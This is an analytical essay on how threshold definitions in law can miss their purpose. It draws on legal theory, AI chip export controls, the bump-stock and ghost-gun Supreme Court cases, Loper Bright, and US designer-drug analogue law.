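# Definitional thresholds in regulation and the gap between text and purpose

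## What a threshold definition does and how it can miss its purpose

Many laws that control dangerous goods identify them with a threshold definition, which makes an item controlled when it has a stated feature or reaches a stated number. Drug schedules, firearms statutes, missile export lists and limits on AI chips all contain such definitions. They help makers, buyers and officials determine whether an item is controlled. But a product can fall just outside the wording and still do what lawmakers wanted to prevent.

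In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of chips that both computed at high speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The chip company Nvidia reduced the data transfer rate of its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing speed the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The sales were lawful, even though the A800 could still do much of the AI training that BIS had meant to hinder.

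Whether that was a slip in one regulation or a weakness of the whole technique depends on how such definitions work.

### The parts of a definition

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2009) uses a provision of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to teach what rules are. The provision bars officers, directors and holders of 10 percent or more of a company's shares from buying and then selling those shares, or selling and then buying them, within six months. Its purpose is to stop insiders from trading on information that the public lacks, but nothing in its wording concerns information.

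The defined object is what the definition applies to, in this provision a pair of trades by an officer, director or large shareholder. The proxy is a measurable property that stands in for the harm. Here it is the time between purchase and sale, which anyone can read off a trading record, whereas what the trader knew is very hard to prove. The number is six months. The counting rule sets what to add up or match, over which unit and how, before anyone compares the result with the number. Here it pairs a purchase with a sale, in either order. The legal consequence is that the insider must hand over the profit, even if he had no inside information.

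Lawmakers can get any of these parts wrong, and each mistake needs a different fix. With the A800, the problem was the property BIS had chosen. In other cases, the problem is the counting rule. For example, a weight limit on parcels achieves little if the sender may split the contents between two parcels.

### Why lawmakers use proxies at all

A legislature can write the purpose into the law instead of a threshold, as Montana did in the 1990s when it dropped its fixed speed limits and required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers, police officers and judges had very different ideas of prudence, enforcement varied widely, and in 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck the provision down as too vague. Schauer, who describes the case, thinks the legislature would probably have restored numerical limits even without the ruling.

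Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers set the law's content before people act or a court or agency sets it afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to do the research in advance. A standard is harder to follow and apply because each person must guess what it will require and each court must work that out afresh. Kaplow's analysis favours rules where the same kind of conduct recurs often, and he adds that people are more likely to act on a law whose content they can easily find out. Goods that cross borders by the thousand fit that description well, since a customs officer can compare a data sheet with a number but can't observe what a chip or a chemical will do two years later.

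A bare statement of purpose also gives power to whoever applies it. Schauer argues that purposes are too easily manipulated to restrain the officials who enforce them, and counts this among the main reasons for fixing a rule in words.

A rule that relies on a proxy is over-inclusive where it catches items its purpose does not cover, and under-inclusive where it misses items its purpose does cover. The standard illustration in Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) is a minimum driving age of 16, which keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds onto it. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing his book *Playing by the Rules*, stresses that Schauer does not consider such rules defective; for him, a counterexample raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

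His reason is that a generalization becomes a rule only when officials follow it even where doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If police could waive the speed limit for everyone who drove well, and fine everyone who drove badly below it, the limit would be a rule of thumb, and drivers would be in the same position as in the Montana example. Rules bind to different degrees, most tightly where their categories are broad and officials are not allowed to consider the purpose behind them.

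In a footnote, Schauer adds a qualification that matters for products built just under a limit. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can easily admit a well-behaved guide dog. Turning away bears and pigs under the same sign takes more authority, because the person at the door is then prohibiting something that the sign's author did not prohibit and may have meant to allow. Officials can therefore make exceptions to an over-inclusive definition as they apply it, while an under-inclusive one tends to stay as it is until someone amends it. Schauer hedges this point, which rests on the view that a wrongful use of official power is worse than a wrongful failure to use it. That view is open to challenge in the control of very dangerous goods.

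### The vehicle in the park and the sleeper in the station

The best-known exchange on how far wording alone can settle what a rule covers appeared in the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are harder to classify. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, where the wording doesn't settle the answer and a judge has to exercise discretion.

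In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied to Hart that even the core of a rule's meaning does not rest on words alone. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought nobody could say whether the truck was a forbidden vehicle without asking what the rule was for. The car looks like an easy case only because a noisy car defeats the rule's purpose, whether that is quiet or the safety of people out walking.

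Fuller gave another example, in which a statute makes it an offence to sleep in any railway station. Police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but was arrested before he fell asleep. Read literally, the statute covers the passenger but not the man with the pillow. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the pillow and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law.

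Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the station is the better example. Someone can always object that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was asleep. Schauer also thinks that Fuller misread Hart, who never claimed that single words carry meaning in isolation, and that Fuller's theory of language undercut his own case. The truck is a hard case only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had asked to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Words therefore have meaning apart from the occasion of their use, which is why they can diverge from a rule's purpose.

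The rule is over-inclusive for the passenger and under-inclusive for the man with the pillow. Replacing a word like "vehicle" with a number removes almost all of Hart's penumbra. If the threshold is 600 gigabytes a second, a chip with a link of 400 clearly falls below it. Unfamiliar units need not make the rule unclear, since, as Schauer points out, technical terms can have a plain meaning among the people who work with them. But Fuller's difficulty remains, and precision may even make it worse, because a designer can aim just below a clear line far more easily than a blurred one.

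Law reports probably understate how often producers design products to fall just below a threshold. Disputes reach court mainly when both sides think they could win, which Schauer's textbook calls the selection effect, and a product that is clearly below the threshold gives the other side little to argue.

### How the gap opens, and who opens it

A misfit is a gap that exists from the day of drafting because the proxy or the defined object was wrong. Fuller's station statute, for example, never covered the man who had not yet fallen asleep. A redesign is a change to a product that takes it outside the definition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) recounts that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get crops with similar qualities that were not technically "genetically modified".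 Drift is a gap that opens without anyone trying to escape the definition, because technology changes while the wording stays the same. For example, an office computer may come to have a speed that only supercomputers once had.

These failures need different remedies. Drift is the most predictable, and lawmakers can prepare for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to arrange in advance for revising them. It recommends allowing for the metric to be replaced as well as its value updated, which is sensible because a new value can't fix a definition that measures the wrong property.

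Redesign, unlike drift, raises a question of blame. Avoidance means lawfully staying outside a rule's wording, while evasion means breaking the rule, usually by concealment. An exporter who ships controlled chips under a false description is evading the rule, and one who ships slower chips is avoiding it. Avoision, a blend of the two words, is conduct on the line between them that keeps to a law's wording but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues took the term from earlier legal scholars, who had applied it to copyright, labour and employment law, and applied it to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

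One paper's catalogue of avoision includes conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent in some way, and is economically rational, for instance because it costs less than compliance. One candidate is the human veneer. The Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy, so a firm might place a person between the software and the decision and argue that the system is no longer an AI system under the Act. People tend to over-rely on automated advice, so the risk might hardly change.

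High compliance costs give firms a reason to get outside the Act's reach, and heavy fines give them a reason to do so without breaking the law. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance costs as much as €400,000 for some systems, and the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little evidence of firms avoiding the Act in this way when they wrote. They argue largely by analogy with older episodes, such as Japan's use of a scientific-research exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year.

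Intent is the awkward one among their criteria because the AI Act has two declared aims, promoting innovation and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm's manoeuvre may serve one while undermining the other. A test based on what happens to the harm avoids part of this difficulty, though someone still has to identify the harm.

### Is it cheap, and does the harm survive?

Two questions separate serious gaps from harmless ones. Is it cheap to get under the threshold? And does the harm survive the change?

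Let *V* be the profit on a product as its maker would build it without regulation, and *V′* the profit on the best version below the threshold, after the expense of redesign. The maker loses *L* = *V* − *V′* by dropping below the threshold. Let *R* be the cost of being regulated, which includes fees, delay and lost customers. The maker redesigns the product when *L* < *R*. Let *H* be the harm that the original product does and *H′* the harm that the redesigned one does. If *H′*/*H* is close to 1, the redesigned product does about as much harm as the original.

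A hypothetical law on electric scooters aims to prevent serious injuries to pedestrians. It requires a licence, rider training and insurance for any scooter whose motor has a rated continuous power above 500 watts. One maker sells 10,000 scooters a year with 600-watt motors and a top speed of 45 kilometres an hour, and they cause 40 serious injuries a year. Regulation would cost the maker €90 a scooter, and lawmakers expect licensing and training to halve the injuries.

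The maker has two options. Its engineers can recertify the same motor at a continuous rating of 490 watts for €15 a scooter, without changing its peak power or top speed. Or they can fit a smaller motor that reaches only 25 kilometres an hour, but buyers will pay less for it, and the maker loses €70 a scooter. If injuries rise in proportion to the energy of impact, which grows with the square of speed, the smaller motor reduces them from 40 to 40 × (25/45)², or about 12.

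| What the maker does | Cost per scooter | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts regulation | €90 | 20 |
| Recertifies the same motor at 490 watts | €15 | 40 |
| Fits a smaller motor | €70 | 12 |

Both redesigns are lawful, and both are worth doing because they cost less than €90. Recertifying the motor prevents no injuries, while fitting the smaller motor prevents more than complying with the law would have. A maker who looks only at cost will recertify, and the law will have achieved nothing. If the drafters had written the counting rule around peak power, recertifying would be useless and the smaller motor would be the cheapest option left. A maker trying to avoid the law would then prevent injuries, as the lawmakers intended. If regulation cost only €60 a scooter, though, the smaller motor would not be worth fitting, and the maker would take out the licences.

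The law professor Dan Burk argues that getting round a regulation can do good. He calls technology that people develop to avoid a rule "perverse innovation". *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a post on a legal blog, reports his reply to the usual complaints that such work may thwart the regulation and that the money might have been better spent. He replies that some of it may turn out to be unexpectedly beneficial. It is difficult to tell the useful kind from the rest. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) borrows the doctrine of equivalents from patent law, under which a rival who swaps one element of a patented invention for a known substitute still infringes. Regulators could likewise disregard trivial or already familiar substitutions, so that only a real invention would take a product outside the rule.

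Burk offers this for fields where the regulator wants to encourage inventing around the rule, and he concedes that it will be hard to predict where perverse innovation will arise or whether it will benefit society. In the scooter example, his device correctly catches the recertified motor. It also catches the smaller motor, a familiar substitution, even though that motor saves 28 people a year from serious injury. Novelty doesn't guarantee safety either. In the seed example, crops from the unregulated methods may be more worrying than those from controlled genetic engineering, according to the same blog post. If so, *H′*/*H* exceeds 1, and the redesign has left the public worse off than the product the regulators had in mind would have.

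The arithmetic so far assumes that a product outside the wording escapes the rule, but courts and agencies sometimes decide otherwise. Burk's examples include Grokster, a file-sharing service whose makers built it to avoid the copyright liability that had shut down Napster, and Aereo, which used an elaborate system of antennas to exploit a gap in copyright law. Both eventually lost in court. Let *p* be the chance that a court or agency treats the redesigned product as covered. The expected cost of recertifying the scooter motor is then 15 + 90*p* euros, even before any penalty, and it exceeds the €70 cost of the smaller motor once *p* is above about 0.61. Where *p* is low, the maker recertifies and the 40 injuries continue. General anti-avoidance rules, which let tax authorities disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to escape tax, work by raising *p*.

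## How courts treat products at the edge of a definition

When a maker designs a product to escape a definition, whether the plan works depends largely on how judges read statutes. A textualist judge asks what the words meant to an ordinary reader when the legislature enacted them and, if the answer is clear, stops there. A purposivist judge also asks what harm the legislature wanted to prevent, and prefers the interpretation that prevents it. Both methods would apply Hart's ban on vehicles in a park to a car. They diverge when a product seems to fall outside the words but does the harm that lawmakers had in mind.

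Two US Supreme Court cases about firearms test the methods. In each, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, applied a decades-old definition to a newer product. ATF lost the first case in June 2024 and won the second nine months later. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett voted against the agency in the first case and for it in the second, and their votes decided both.

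### A rifle with a bump stock

The Supreme Court's decision in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) depended on a definition of "machine gun" that Congress wrote in 1934, when gangsters were using such guns to rob banks and murder rivals. The definition covers a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". It excludes a semiautomatic rifle because the shooter has to engage the trigger again for each shot. A bump stock is an accessory that helps the shooter re-engage the trigger very rapidly.

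In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared rates of fire. An ordinary person fires about 60 rounds a minute from an AR-15, a common semiautomatic rifle, and a professional sport shooter fires up to 180. With a bump stock, the rate rises to between 400 and 800, close enough to the 700 to 950 of the military's M16 that, judged by rate of fire, most of the harm remains despite the different design.

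ATF had concluded on more than ten occasions, under several administrations, that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman using bump stocks fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to ban the devices, but none became law. In 2018 ATF issued a rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns and ordered owners to destroy or surrender them within 90 days or face prosecution. Michael Cargill handed in two under protest and sued.

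Six justices sided with him. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the physical movement of the trigger that fires the gun. That movement happens once for every shot, with or without a bump stock, which only shortens the time between shots. Thomas added that even if one function of the trigger did fire several shots, it would not do so "automatically", because the shooter must also keep up the right pressure with the other hand.

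Thomas's best argument was that ATF applied its reasoning inconsistently. ATF reasoned that a shooter with a bump stock acts on the trigger once and then merely maintains pressure. But a skilled shooter can fire continuously in the same way without any accessory. Thomas argued that ATF's reasoning should therefore also apply to a rifle without a bump stock, which ATF agreed is not a machine gun.

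Sotomayor accepted the majority's dictionary definitions but drew the opposite conclusion about what the text meant. She read the function of a trigger as what it enables a shooter to do, so a "single function" is a single act that starts a sequence of shots. She noted that in 1934 the president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress, had used it interchangeably with "a single pull of the trigger", and that the House and Senate committee reports explained the definition in the same way. At oral argument, Cargill's lawyer could not point to anything from the period that supported a mechanical meaning. Sotomayor also argued that a gun can fire "automatically" even if the shooter must keep pressing, since the same is true of an M16, which everybody agrees is a machine gun.

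Sotomayor had the better evidence on the historical meaning of the phrase. Her argument is weakest on the skilled shooter who bump fires without an accessory. She replied that he has to control the recoil and his finger position by strength and skill, which the bump stock does for him. That sensibly explains why the device is dangerous, but it makes the classification depend on how much help a shooter gets, and Thomas could fairly answer that Congress wrote nothing about that.

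The two sides also disagreed about purpose. American courts recognise a presumption against ineffectiveness, which counts against any interpretation that would let offenders easily evade a law. The Supreme Court applied it as early as 1824. Sotomayor thought the presumption plainly applied to a product whose sellers advertised it as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". She wrote that a ban on M16s is far less effective if a buyer can fit an accessory to an AR-15 and fire at the same rate. Thomas answered that the presumption protects laws from becoming useless, and that this law still covered every traditional machine gun. In his view, a law isn't useless just because Congress drew its line more narrowly than one of the law's possible purposes might suggest.

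Thomas observed that Congress could have tied the definition to rate of fire but chose the trigger instead. He treated that proxy as the law and left any gap between proxy and harm for Congress to address. Rate of fire would have tracked the harm more closely, but it is awkward to measure. The same AR-15 fires 60 rounds a minute for one person and 180 for another, so the drafters would have needed a counting rule that specified the shooter.

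Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority and wrote a three-paragraph concurrence that is the clearest statement of the textual method in the case. He had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, and he accepted that the Las Vegas shooting had shown the two to be equally lethal. But he wrote that an event can strengthen the case for amending a law without changing its meaning, and that Congress was free to amend this one.

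### A kit of unfinished parts

The second definition dates from the Gun Control Act of 1968. Anyone in the business of making or selling firearms must hold a licence, keep records, check buyers' backgrounds and mark each weapon with a serial number. The Act covers any "weapon" that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It separately covers the "frame or receiver" of such a weapon, the main structural part that houses the firing mechanism.

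In 1968 few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. New materials and 3D printing changed that, and companies began to sell kits of parts that buyers could finish themselves. Some sellers maintained that a kit was not a firearm, and sold theirs without serial numbers or background checks. Police forces sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government reported that almost all of the attempts to trace them failed.

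In 2022, ATF issued a rule applying the Act to kits that a buyer could readily complete, taking into account the time, expertise and equipment required. The rule also covered partly complete frames and receivers, but not raw material such as an unformed block of metal. Makers and hobbyists sued before it took effect, and two lower courts agreed that the Act could not cover any kit, however complete. The Supreme Court reversed by a vote of 7 to 2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

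Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the word "weapon". It is an artifact noun, a word for a thing people make. Speakers usually identify such things by their intended function, so they sometimes use the word before the thing is finished. A novelist asks a friend to read her new novel when she has only a draft, and a man who has bought a flat-packed table says he has bought a table. Similarly, a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch thought an ordinary speaker could also call a complete kit a weapon, particularly one sold as "Buy Build Shoot".

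Congress itself had used the word "weapon" in this way, and without that, examples from everyday speech would have been weak support. The definition names the starter gun, which fires blanks at sporting events and needs work before it can fire a bullet. It also covers weapons that "may readily" be converted, so Congress must have expected some objects to count as weapons before they could shoot.

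The Court also used the starter gun as a rough measure of "readily", for which the definition gives no number. Congress named starter guns in the definition, so they must meet the test, and a person without special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour. In an ATF trial, somebody who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit completed it in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that if the starter gun qualifies, the kit must as well.

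Thomas, now in dissent, thought the majority had read the statute as if it were casual conversation. He read the mention of starter guns as an exception that Congress had added to the ordinary meaning of "weapon", which did not justify adding others. His objection was stronger for frames and receivers, because Congress wrote "readily be converted" into the clause on weapons but not into the clause covering them, and courts normally presume that such an omission is deliberate. ATF had made the same argument in a 2021 court filing. Gorsuch replied that the agency had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and that the challengers said they did not object to that older practice.

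Much of the rest of the outcome depended on the form of the lawsuit. The challengers attacked the whole rule before ATF had applied it to anyone, which lawyers call a facial challenge. The government argued that they therefore had to show the rule was inconsistent with the Act on its face, and that a few invalid applications would not be enough. The challengers did not dispute this standard in their briefs, and the Supreme Court assumed it was correct. Under that standard, one kit that clearly fell within the Act was enough for the challenge to fail.

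The agency's victory in Bondi v. VanDerStok was narrower than the 7–2 vote suggests, because the Court required only that the rule be valid for some products. Gorsuch compared the problem to a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. He declined to say when a kit becomes too incomplete, or takes too much work to finish, to count as a weapon. He also left open whether ATF may consider a seller's instructions and tools when deciding whether a part is a frame or receiver. Alito said he would have joined the majority if he had been sure it was using the right test for a facial challenge, and stressed that the Court had approved the rule for only two nearly complete products. Thomas thought it absurd to apply the majority's test to a definition. He argued that if a statute covers motorcycles and an agency defines "motorcycle" to include any motorized vehicle, the definition is wrong even though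 some motorized vehicles are motorcycles.

ATF won the second case more because of the statute's wording than because of any new sympathy for purpose. Both definitions contain words meant to stop avoidance. The 1934 law also covers weapons "designed to shoot" automatically, weapons that can readily be restored to do so, and parts for converting a weapon into a machine gun. But each of those phrases still depends on the single function of the trigger, so none could help ATF once the majority had decided that a bump stock did not meet that test. A kit differs from a gun in being unfinished, and the 1968 law's phrase about ready conversion addresses that difference.

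### Holding to the words or following the purpose

The case for holding to the text is strongest where a mistake can send someone to prison. People need to know what the law forbids before they act, and before the rule, ATF had repeatedly assured bump stock buyers that the devices were not machine guns. The rule gave owners 90 days to comply, so a Federalist Society commentary on *Cargill* goes too far in saying that the agency made them criminals retroactively by changing its interpretation. But they still had to give up property they had bought in reliance on official advice, even though the statute had not changed.

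Under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The appeals court that ruled for Cargill relied on this rule. In 1992 the Supreme Court applied it in favour of a company that sold a pistol with a kit for turning it into a short-barrelled rifle. Thomas thought that precedent should have protected the sellers in *VanDerStok*. Gorsuch answered that lenity has no role where the text, context and structure of a statute settle the question.

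There are other ways of protecting people who make honest mistakes. Kavanaugh, concurring in *VanDerStok*, admitted that the line between a covered kit and an uncovered one was not entirely clear. But the government can punish a breach of the licensing, record-keeping or serial-number rules only if the accused knew that his conduct was unlawful. Background checks worried him more, because the prosecution has to prove only that the accused knew the facts. He relied on the government's statement that it would "likely" not charge someone who was unaware of breaking the law, which is a fairly weak guarantee. Sotomayor pointed out that a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF for classification before selling it.

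A private owner who relied on ATF's letters thus has a strong claim to fair notice. The claim is weaker for a company that studies a definition in order to build something just outside it, because the company knowingly takes a risk. It knows which harm the lawmakers were worried about, and it can ask the agency about the product or set a price that covers the risk. Judges have difficulty treating the two differently because a single definition usually governs both, and a ruling on the company's product also binds the people who bought it.

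A second argument for following the text, which Alito made, is that Congress should repair a bad definition. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban on bump stocks, had said much the same in 2018, when she warned that ATF lacked the authority for its rule and that a ban required legislation. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued about *VanDerStok* that when existing laws don't address a new situation, legislators should write new ones instead of pretending that the old laws already cover it.

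One objection to leaving the matter to legislatures is that they may not act. Bills on bump stocks failed in 2017, and later attempts in 2021 and 2023 stalled, although a bump stock had been used in the deadliest mass shooting in the country's history. Alito suspected that Congress might have legislated if ATF had not acted first. That is possible, since the agency began to reconsider its position while the first bills were pending, but nobody can test it. A failed bill is also hard to interpret. It may show that Congress is unable to act, or that too few members wanted the ban. In the second case, a court that extends the old definition gives the side that lost the vote what it wanted.

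The textual method also limits what agencies can do. If ATF can decide in 2018 that a definition covers what it had excluded as recently as April 2017, a later administration can reverse that decision, and what counts as a crime will change with elections. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* describes the ghost-gun rule as another case of unaccountable officials legislating in place of Congress. But Congress gave ATF the power to make the rules needed to carry out the 1968 Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurring, concluded that a court should check whether the agency had exceeded the statute's limits, not whether it had made the choice judges would have made.

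One argument for considering a law's purpose is that it makes the law harder to avoid. If courts consider only the text, makers know exactly how far they can go, and the more carefully they design around a definition, the safer they are from regulation. Sotomayor made this argument in *Cargill*, and it is especially strong for goods that cause grave harm before a legislature can respond. Judges who consider purpose can also apply a law sensibly to products its drafters could not have imagined, such as a gun kit made with a 3D printer.

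A statute rarely has one purpose, and whether it covers a product can depend on how broadly a judge states that purpose. Suppose that Congress wanted in 1934 to keep very rapid fire out of civilian hands. A bump stock defeats that aim, but so does a skilled shooter with an ordinary rifle, whom nobody thinks the Act covers. Suppose instead that Congress wanted, as Sotomayor put it, to stop devices that spare the shooter from pulling the trigger repeatedly. The Act then covers the bump stock but not the skilled shooter. Her version fits the law better, but choosing between the two purposes already decides the case, as Schauer's warning about manipulable purposes would suggest.

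The purpose of the 1968 Act is easier to identify. Congress wanted to keep guns from criminals and to let the police trace those used in crimes. A kit sold with no background check or serial number defeats both aims, and a gun assembled from it may be worse for the police than a conventional one because they cannot trace it. A judge who relied on the Act's purpose would have reached Gorsuch's result much more easily. Gorsuch's method still had an advantage for regulated firms, because sellers could compare their products with a starter gun that an untrained person can convert in under an hour.

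### What *Loper Bright* changed

The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* two weeks after *Cargill* and before the second firearms case. A federal agency had required some Atlantic herring boats to pay for the observers they carried, at up to $710 a day. The statute allowed the agency to put observers on boats and required three other groups of vessels to pay for them, but did not mention payment by the herring fleet. Lower courts upheld the rule by deferring to the agency.

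They were following the *Chevron* doctrine. Under it, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court applied what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. Dewey and Jenks (2024) note that the doctrine had stood for 40 years and see its end as part of a series of decisions limiting federal agencies' authority.

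According to SCOTUSblog's case summary, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts must now exercise independent judgment about whether an agency has acted within its powers, and may not defer to the agency simply because a statute is ambiguous. This can change the outcome of close cases. If a judge finds a definition ambiguous as applied to a new product, and considers the agency's reading reasonable but the maker's slightly better, the maker now wins, whereas under *Chevron* the agency would have won. An agency that wants to extend an old definition to a new product therefore has to persuade the court that its reading is right, not just permissible.

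Agencies still have some influence over how courts read statutes. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recalled an older practice of respecting official interpretations, especially those that dated from around the time of the statute and had stayed the same since. Such an interpretation can inform a judge's decision but does not control it. Gorsuch cited *Loper Bright* on this point in *VanDerStok* and counted ATF's decades of regulating some unfinished frames as evidence of what the Act meant. Boden (2025), in *Ghost guns case shows justices seriously engaging with statutory text*, observes that both the majority and the dissent examined the wording closely and did not defer to the agency.

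The bump-stock rule would have done badly by this standard, because ATF had consistently taken the opposite position for almost a decade. Thomas used that record against the agency in *Cargill* even without *Loper Bright*. An agency's early advice to makers therefore matters more now, since telling a company that its borderline product is lawful creates evidence against any later change of position. An agency that says nothing for years also has no settled practice to cite.

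An agency that writes its own thresholds can revise them instead of asking a court to read them broadly. ATF had to work with definitions that only Congress could amend, but BIS sets the numbers for AI chips by regulation. If a new chip falls just below the limit, BIS can change the limit, provided that it stays within the powers Congress has given it.

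## Controlled drugs: lists, classes and effects

Drug agencies have long been able to revise their own definitions. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a substance to the controlled list by regulation, and in an emergency it can do so temporarily before the usual procedure is complete. The lists still did not cover some new drugs, so legislators adopted broader definitions, based first on similarity to a listed drug, then on membership of a chemical family and, in the United Kingdom, on any effect on the mind.

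### Lists of named substances

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, which people may lawfully handle only in federally approved research. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, is in Schedule II because doctors use it to treat pain, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains. Most entries in the schedules are names of chemicals, so a laboratory can normally settle whether the law covers a seized powder by identifying the molecule in it.

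But a chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule makes a new one that is not on the list. In 1985 the Senate Judiciary Committee reported that police were one step behind underground chemists who did this. Their products became known as designer drugs. *Stranger Than Fiction* (2015), a law review article, describes such a drug as one synthesized from common chemicals, not controlled because of its unusual structure, and usually sold under an exotic name. The redesign takes little effort, and the drug is still harmful. It may even be more dangerous than the original, since nobody has tested it.

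Faster listing is only a partial solution because officials need evidence of harm before they ban a new drug permanently, and much of that evidence comes from people who have already taken it. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 allows ministers to ban a substance for 12 months while their advisers study it, but someone still has to notice the substance first.

### Similar to a listed drug

Congress tried to cover new drugs in advance with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the Act, courts treat an "analogue" of a controlled drug as a Schedule I substance if it is intended for human consumption. The definition of an analogue has three clauses. The first requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The second requires a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that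 of such a drug. The third covers a substance that the seller claims or intends to have such an effect. Congress put "or" between the last two clauses and no conjunction after the first, so prosecutors argued that meeting any one of the three was enough.

A federal judge in Colorado rejected that reading in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), holding that an analogue must resemble a controlled drug in structure and also in its actual, claimed or intended effect. Otherwise, Judge Babcock reasoned, concentrated caffeine or alcohol would be an analogue because of its effect alone, and so would powdered sugar that somebody passed off as cocaine. He also noted that an earlier House bill had the word "and" after the first clause, and he could find no explanation for its removal. Other courts reached the same conclusion, as the appeals court noted in *United States v. Roberts*.

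The structural requirement keeps coffee outside the law, but it also makes each case depend on whether molecules are substantially similar in structure, which chemists have no agreed method of deciding. The defendants in *Forbes* had allegedly sold AET, an antidepressant that Upjohn marketed in the 1960s and that left the market after some patients suffered toxic side effects. Two chemical suppliers still sold it to the public without restriction. Prosecutors alleged that it was an analogue of DMT and DET, two Schedule I drugs. One DEA chemist testified that the structures were substantially similar because all three molecules belong to the same family. Another DEA chemist, who focused on a different part of the molecule, testified that they were not.

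In 1990 a federal prosecutor had declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this disagreement, and Forbes had obtained a copy of the report recording that decision. Babcock dismissed the case, ruling that the definition was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET because it gave no fair warning and allowed arbitrary enforcement. He added that the defendants were not the underground chemists Congress had worried about.

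The ruling covered only AET. A federal appeals court later rejected a vagueness challenge that relied on *Forbes* (Justia). Defendants have kept raising vagueness challenges for other drugs, and in the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024) they asked the Supreme Court whether the law was void for vagueness as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid.

Babcock had also objected that a person could break the law without knowing that a drug's structure resembled that of an illegal one. The Supreme Court considered what a defendant must know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, FindLaw). Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects similar to those of cocaine and methamphetamine. The trial judge told the jury to convict if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects substantially similar to those of a controlled drug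 and had meant people to consume it.

The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove that a defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show either that he knew the drug laws covered the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

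This protects the courier who has no idea what he is carrying better than the chemist who chose a molecule because of what it resembles, which seems the right way round. It doesn't fully solve the problem in *Forbes*. Nobody could have known that AET was substantially similar to DMT while DEA's own chemists disagreed about it. A prosecutor would have to use the other route and prove that the seller believed the drug was illegal, perhaps from the way he concealed his business. Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the result, doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough to convict. He pointed out that two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, are both also recreational drugs, and asked readers which one was controlled. (It is hydrocodone.)

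Sellers had studied the law closely. McFadden often labelled his powders "not for human consumption", a phrase taken from the statute. GovInfo's official text shows that Congress amended the provision in 2018. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §813*, courts can now consider how a seller marketed a product, whether it works for its stated use and whether its price makes sense for that use. A label alone does not prove that a product was not meant for human consumption.

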